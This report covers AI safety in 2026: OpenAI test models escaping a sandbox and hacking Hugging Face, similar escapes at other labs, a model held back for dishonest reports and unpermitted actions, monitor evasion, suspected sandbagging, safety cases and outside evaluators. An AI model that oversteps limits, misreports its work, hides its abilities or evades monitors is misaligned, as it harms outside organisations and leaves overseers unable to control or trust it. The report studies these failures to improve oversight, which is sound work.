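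Open-weight models were also generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said organisations that host an open-weight model themselves want it to have "reasonable alignment built in". Better training would help those organisations but would do much less against an attacker, who can retrain the model to remove that alignment.

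A shared minimum could therefore fix much of the unevenness among closed models, because Google and SpaceXAI can copy defences that already work elsewhere. It can't do the same for open-weight models, because their users can leave out the filters and monitors. This is why Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would use them. A useful minimum for these models would have to limit the dangerous abilities they have at release, and a jailbreak test can't measure those abilities if the model refuses its requests.

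## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: release safeguards missing from internal tests (July 2026)

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI applied several safeguards to the models its customers used at the time, but most were missing from the test. The company had deliberately switched some off and had not extended others to this kind of work.

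The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it, told the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert about unusual activity on its own network led staff to the test on 19 July. They found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore noticed the attack at least three days before OpenAI did.

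### Why a developer tests without safeguards

If a model refuses a task, developers cannot tell whether the model could have done it, so they measure dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. OpenAI ran its ExploitGym test without the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. It also let some of the models reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the upper limit of their ability. OpenAI uses such results to decide which safeguards a model will need at release.

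OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure of the incident that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because the test was about hacking. That explains the missing classifiers, but it explains less well why the other safeguards were missing.

| Safeguard for customers | What OpenAI found afterwards | Would it have spoiled the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | They would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe | Yes, by blocking the test itself |
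| Standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the software that runs the model as an agent | They can cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold | Possibly, by making the model more cautious |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined | Not if it blocked only actions outside the test |
| Monitors that read the model's written reasoning | They would have raised an alarm before the intrusion | No |

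The last column is a judgement about what each safeguard does, and OpenAI's figures for the middle two rows come from preliminary experiments. Still, developers can monitor a model's attack on its assigned target without helping or hindering it, so they have no reason to turn monitoring off when they measure the model's full ability.

OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of AI for coding. But according to an employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company didn't monitor by default.

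### What an earlier alarm would have been worth

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse. The models also made their behaviour easy to detect by writing down what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued anyway.

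A day's warning helps only if someone then stops the test, and OpenAI had already had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw a model reach the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the models' activity had knocked out an internal service. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders handling that incident didn't grasp the significance of the models' behavior, some of which the other team had seen in May. Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* called the episode a colossal failure of supervision and procedure, on top of the technical failures.

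In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters doubts that monitoring a model's reasoning offers much practical protection, because recognising bad behaviour in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert on 1 in 100,000. Staff get 10 false alerts a day, which they can handle. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, they get 1,000 false alerts a day, which would take 500 hours to check at half an hour each. They would soon start dismissing alerts, including real ones. OpenAI's finding that its monitor would have caught this incident gives little indication of how many false alerts the monitor would also have raised.

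### Safeguards tied to release

The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Safeguards required before release would never have applied to it, however capable it became. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched publicly on 9 July. From that day, the public used it with filters, while copies ran inside the company without them.

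Concentrating safeguards on release no longer makes sense once a model can act on computer systems for days without supervision, because it can then do harm without a malicious user. The models running inside the company are also the newest, which staff understand least. Developers and regulators had good reason to focus on release when chatbots could only answer questions, because a chatbot did harm mainly through its users, and an unreleased model had few.

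Company policies did cover some internal work. Anthropic's rules on protecting model weights applied before release, and OpenAI's framework set a risk level that called for action during development. Experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) thought the models had reached a level at which OpenAI's published policy required it to pause their development. But a developer usually learns a model's level by testing it. If the level determines the safeguards, the developer runs the most dangerous test before knowing which safeguards it needs. A developer can avoid this by assuming, before testing, that each new model will be at least as capable as the last.

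Booth reported in July that no law governed the security of internal deployments and that nothing required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier models, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first contained the damage by blocking ExploitGym from running, shutting down the research model and locking away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones.

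In the first of its lasting changes, OpenAI now requires code from high-risk models to run inside a virtual machine, which separates it from the computer underneath. Two independent sets of network controls limit what the code can reach. OpenAI designed the new system on the assumption that some part of it will fail, whereas the old one depended too heavily on a single shared service staying secure.

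OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests in which they can use tools. For the more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers every use involving tools. This threshold is much easier to apply than one based on a level of danger that staff have yet to measure, because they can compare a new model with one they already know. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. The company had also begun reviewing models at several stages before release.

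Severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default after a severe alert, whereas in June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the June alert had counted as severe, the new rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the intrusion, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real.

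The rule's strength depends on which alerts OpenAI classes as severe, and nobody outside the company decides that. A pause also holds up colleagues' research, so staff may feel pressure to call a doubtful alert false. OpenAI is building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, and it plans to write down who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI is also changing the tests and the training. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in unauthorised messages to one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Models previously had little reason to give up, so OpenAI now rewards them for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

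### Similar cases at other companies

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three in which Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations. The tests were supposed to be sealed off, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Even at this low rate, about 1 in 47,000, a company that runs tests on this scale should expect several break-ins.

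In late September, Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Anthropic had since reported a fourth case and that Meta had disclosed that one of its models also reached beyond a test environment. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's commissioner for digital technology, has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and at independent organisations that test models.

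These may not be the first such failures. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Anthropic learned of one in the spring when a researcher received an email from a model that shouldn't have been able to send it. Anthropic found its three cases only by looking for them, so a developer with no known cases may not have looked for any.

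September's White House accord commits its six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to monitoring models during training as well as deployment, and to ensuring that models don't get into computer systems in unintended ways. Keeping these commitments would close the gap. The accord creates no legal duty to do so, though President Trump called it morally binding.

### Does European law reach a test?

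The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including losing control of a model. On 2 August, three weeks after the intrusion, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes that the Act generally does not cover internal research models, and Küsters thinks it probably did not require the Hugging Face incident to be reported.

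A Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, which Punto Informatico quotes. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but considers that they apply once a model leaves the test and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. This would be an awkward rule for safeguards, because a developer would learn that it had a duty to contain its model only after failing to do so. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter raise another possibility, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would cover the developer's conduct before the escape, but it is harder to reconcile with the exemption.

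The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so if OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, it couldn't describe later tests of that model as happening before release. But this argument wouldn't cover the unreleased prototype, which carried out most of the activity in the incident.

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.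 The questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either broke the law. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). For a company with sales of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation of its frontier law. The wording of the exemption has not changed since July, but the Commission now says it can apply the Act to some escapes from tests. The companies may challenge that in court.

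### An engineering failure, or a case for outside rules?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, thinks much of this was ordinary bad security. She told Booth that software sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that the environment was never really sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often keep critical systems physically disconnected from the internet. OpenAI found that safeguards it already had would have flagged the attack, which supports her view. Anthropic's cases also support it, since they needed no new hacking technique.

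Others doubt that better engineering will be enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network supports stronger containment but wants people to prepare for the possibility that even best practice fails. The OpenAI employee said nobody can patch everything a creative AI can do. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer didn't want, to solve hard tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise argues that people who play this down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

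Both explanations can be true, since the models would have stayed inside the test if it had been better sealed or if better training had kept them from trying to leave. But the explanations lead to different remedies as AI takes on more work inside companies. A developer can run a hacking test on disconnected machines if it loads the necessary software beforehand. It can't disconnect a model that helps staff write and run the company's code, because that model needs access to real systems to be useful. For internal deployment, developers have to rely more on monitoring and on how the model behaves.

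Calling the incident an engineering failure also doesn't show that companies can be left to fix it. OpenAI had a suitable monitor but hadn't connected it to its most dangerous tests, and safety rules in other industries exist to prevent this kind of omission. The best argument against new rules is that OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards within weeks, faster than any legislature could have acted, and delayed its own research to do it. But it made these changes after a public accident, and it can reverse them without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

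A badly chosen rule might not have helped either. If the law had required developers to test hacking ability in an isolated environment, OpenAI would have believed in June that it was complying. If developers had instead been required to monitor every such test and report any escape to a regulator, it would have been harder to comply in name only. Monitoring would have put a working alarm on ExploitGym, and reporting might have brought in outsiders in May, when a model first reached the internet and OpenAI's staff didn't see what that meant.

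## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release held back, and the use of safety cases

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. The next day OpenAI published guidelines for writing safety cases, the structured arguments that operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms use to justify running them. OpenAI had been rebuilding its internal safeguards since its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It also needed a way to decide when a model was safe enough to train, use or sell.

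### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.1

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview at length. But the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

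The improvement and the failures may be connected, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI had made this point about another model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July. When staff used that model for long tasks, they saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quoted Jain as speaking of a "trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. But OpenAI hasn't shown that persistence caused GPT-6.1's problems.

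The Journal's report didn't name the two evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Without the scores or the pass mark, an outsider can't tell whether the model narrowly missed the standard or fell far below it. It is also unclear who made the final decision, though researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

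Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. A coding agent that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a safety problem. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. Still, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had the better model at the time, so OpenAI gave up a chance to catch up. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company would hold back a model that its customers loved but that was dangerous to other people.

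### How GPT-6.2 compared

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main findings of the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds results from simulated workplace tasks. The table compares both models with GPT-6 Astra.

| Measure | GPT-6.1 Astra (held back) | GPT-6.2 Astra (released) |
|---|---|---|
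| Honest reports of its own work | Worse | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Staying within the task | Worse | Fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks |
| Most other alignment tests | Not reported | About the same |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Not reported | Worse at first, then partly corrected |
| Signs of knowing it is being tested | Not reported | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Not reported | Better at evading them in some tests |

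OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to match the old one on every measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at mentioning obstacles, such as a missing file, and this fault is similar to one that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without GPT-6.1's results. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. Customers who run the model through other software would presumably have to add their own instructions.

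The last two rows affect how far the others can be trusted. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores overstate how well it will behave in use. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, especially as the models become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

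The same doubt applies to tests of dangerous knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, but an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test. The disagreement doesn't prove this, since the two sets of tests may measure different skills. But a developer that relies on capability thresholds needs to know which explanation is right, because a model that hides its ability could score below a threshold it is capable of exceeding.

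### Three stages, with a review before each

On 18 November OpenAI described its review process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model begins in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in sandboxes. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external release. It needs a safety review before each move.

OpenAI combines several layers of protection and relies on different ones at each stage. During training it can't yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends on containment and monitoring. The training environment has no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of it to find weaknesses. The need for this was clear on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable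 models for 11 days. The pause did not include GPT-6.1 Astra.

Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding software and live monitoring.

A system called Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That doesn't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem and decide to act, which is where OpenAI failed before the Hugging Face break-in in July. If Control Room itself fails, jobs get no further output from the models. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job that runs AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Staff therefore can't leave the safety case until the work is finished.

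OpenAI commits itself less firmly to involving its senior committees. It writes that its judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which doesn't oblige it to take any particular model to either body. Readers can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, and researchers can test GPT-6.2, but readers can't see the pass marks for each stage or whether a review has ever kept a model from reaching employees. Some outside evidence should come from Apollo Research, one of four assessors OpenAI has let in, which will test, among other claims, whether monitors would detect a model working against its safeguards (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

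### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case sets out the reasoning that such a review would otherwise leave implicit. It starts with a main claim, for example that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It then gives narrower claims that would together make the main claim true, and evidence for them, such as test results or maintenance records. The argument explains why the evidence supports each narrower claim and why those claims are enough to establish the main one.

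People often leave the argument out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence. A model's failure on a hacking test would be evidence, but the safety case's author still has to explain why it means the model can't carry out a new kind of attack. Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree, partly because a diagram makes such gaps easier to see.

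Feakins and colleagues trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. British railways had a similar requirement from 1994, when they were being privatised, until safety certificates replaced it in 2006. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases drawn in the most common tree notation.

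These industries adopted safety cases because one detailed rulebook can't cover every plant or platform. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show how its installation meets it. In Britain the goal is usually to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

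*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent and claims that the agent will hide a failed step from its user in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The company has run 6,000 test tasks and found no concealment. All figures here are invented.

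| Narrower claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely hides failures in tests | No cases found in 6,000 tasks | Strong |
| The grader notices hidden failures | It found 90% of those that staff had planted | Fairly strong |
| The test tasks resemble customers' work | Staff drew them from six months of real use | Moderate |
| The agent behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | It seldom mentions being tested | **Weakest link** |

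If 6,000 tasks show no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 6,000, or 0.05%, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. The grader misses a tenth of failures, so the company divides by 0.9 and gets about 0.056%, which is still below the 0.1% in the claim.

But an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 1,200 tasks are then evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound rises to about 0.28% and the results no longer support the claim. To support it again, the company would need nearly 17,000 clean tasks, or tests that are harder to recognise.

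Laying out the argument shows the company where to focus its effort. Running another 1,000 tests of the same kind would barely help, while studying what the agent does when it thinks nobody is watching could settle whether the argument holds. If the company can't find that out, it could make a weaker claim or have a second model check the agent's reports.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

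In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot sabotage risk report, which applied this kind of reasoning to a model already in use. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic assessed the risk that the model would, on its own initiative, misuse its access in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely, for example by weakening safety research or planting hidden behaviour in a future model. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

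The argument relied mainly on Anthropic's moderate confidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Anthropic didn't think these two points were enough on their own, so it also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

METR reviewed the unredacted report and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. This was useful because Anthropic could fix a weak argument before relying on it for a more dangerous model. However, METR pointed out that criticising a case Anthropic had built from its own evidence differs from having an outsider build one independently. A reviewer can readily spot a bad inference but may not know about a worrying experiment that the developer left out.

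The second support will probably weaken first, because a case that relies on a model being unable to sabotage undetected becomes less convincing as models improve. OpenAI has already found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. Later cases will have to rely more on the model's goals, which are harder to test, or on stronger monitoring.

### When the author wants the answer to be yes

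The usual cautionary example for safety cases is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in the Nimrod Review of 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. More than 40% of the hazards listed in the safety case were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified". QinetiQ, an outside adviser, had failed to stop these failings.

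Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a decision. AI developers have a strong motive to produce them, since the company that writes the safety case also wants to sell the model. An author who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report can conclude that the risk is high, which a safety case cannot do without failing at its purpose.

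Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the way AI researchers have used the method. Haddon-Cave's findings weaken this reply because British military aviation had plenty of experience with safety engineering and still produced an empty document. The method helps only if somebody can stop a project when its safety case is unconvincing.

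OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to provide such people. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers review each case, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The guidelines also call for written dissents, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take the case seriously but perhaps also to prefer one that looks tidy. The veto holders are all employees, and Mowshowitz would ideally give a veto to the board and to technical staff as well.

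Another suggestion is to have a second team write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but a company might still learn something from paying capable people to attack its own argument.

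### Arguing without a record of failures

AI developers lack the long failure records of older industries, and they replace their models too quickly to build such records. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face.

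Safety engineers do accept arguments without precise failure rates, and Feakins and colleagues think many mathematical methods used elsewhere will be hard to apply to frontier models. Some parts of the system also outlast any one model, so a developer can record how often its sandboxes leak and its monitors miss something. OpenAI collects such data without waiting for an accident by attacking its own training environment. But if each new model is better at defeating the safeguards than the last, these records will make the safeguards look more reliable than they are.

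Catastrophic harm is also hard to fit into risk assessments, which usually combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it outweighs everything else, and no model could pass the assessment. Feakins and colleagues suggest that "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the problem, because a developer may stop adding protections once the cost is grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate if the harm is infinite. Even with a safety case, someone still has to decide what small chance of catastrophe is tolerable.

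### Starting the case before the model exists

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises most AI safety cases for starting too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Passengers trust an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to begin the safety case before training and keep revising it until they retire the model.

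In practice, a developer would keep a log of hazards and what it did about each one. If the hazard is a model helping someone make biological weapons, the log might list the risks that remain after data filtering and refusal training, and the further safeguards that cover some of them. A named person would then decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. People allowed to read such a record for GPT-6.1 would learn who decided and on what grounds, which has been left open.

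The paper's example safety case illustrates the format more than it proves anything. It covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and takes its evidence from existing research instead of tests on a particular system. The paper also acknowledges that AI lacks detailed industry standards like those carmakers use to derive their safety requirements.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach by requiring a safety case before research jobs run. But its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal use and release. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case by stage, because a decision in training can cause a failure much later. For example, if a developer rewards persistence in training, the people reviewing the release need to know.

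Companies in the older industries also had to convince someone outside the company. An offshore operator couldn't run its platform until the safety regulator had accepted its case, whereas OpenAI's managers approve OpenAI's cases. On 1 December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The perplexity figures it has published for its own models come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify those either.

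## Outside evaluators and auditors at AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outside safety researchers to work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Anthropic gave one team nearly the same access as an employee, while OpenAI gave its evaluators much less. Both arrangements let them check some claims that the public otherwise has to take on trust. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had described this problem a year earlier, saying in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework".

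### Employee-like access and agreed scopes

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, but the METR staff can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

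Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November instead give four organisations specific jobs, which Mowshowitz describes in detail.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
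| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask for redactions and a delay before publication. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it may withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

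The two arrangements differ most when an evaluator hears about something unexpected. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI hasn't approved that engineer as a contact, Apollo has to involve the company before continuing the conversation. Apollo can't publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, and the logs Apollo would need for that may fall outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, which would tell readers that something was missing but not whether it was serious.

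Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

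Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason for the firings was improper sharing of information during outside safety work. Fair or not, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

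A narrow scope can suit a small team, which can answer four specific questions properly in four months but may not get through much if it is free to look at everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

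A simple calculation supports Krell. If evaluators can read a random 5% of a company's records, they have about an even chance of finding a problem that appears in 14 records, but only a 5% chance of finding one that appears in a single record. They will therefore find recurring problems more easily than isolated ones, unless somebody tells them where to look. That makes it especially valuable for evaluators to talk freely with employees, which is the part of their work that OpenAI restricts most.

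Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company has written that a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Yet SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval before it publishes. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some of that material is too dangerous to publish, but redactions could remove it, as they do for METR. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

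### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most important finding so far came from a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement. Between mid-August and late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and let METR conduct about 15 interviews with key staff.

On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Inside access affected the estimate. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times from test scores that included newer unreleased models, while Anthropic's documentation for a recent model had put it at 1.7 (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

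The same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's public August report, concluding that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

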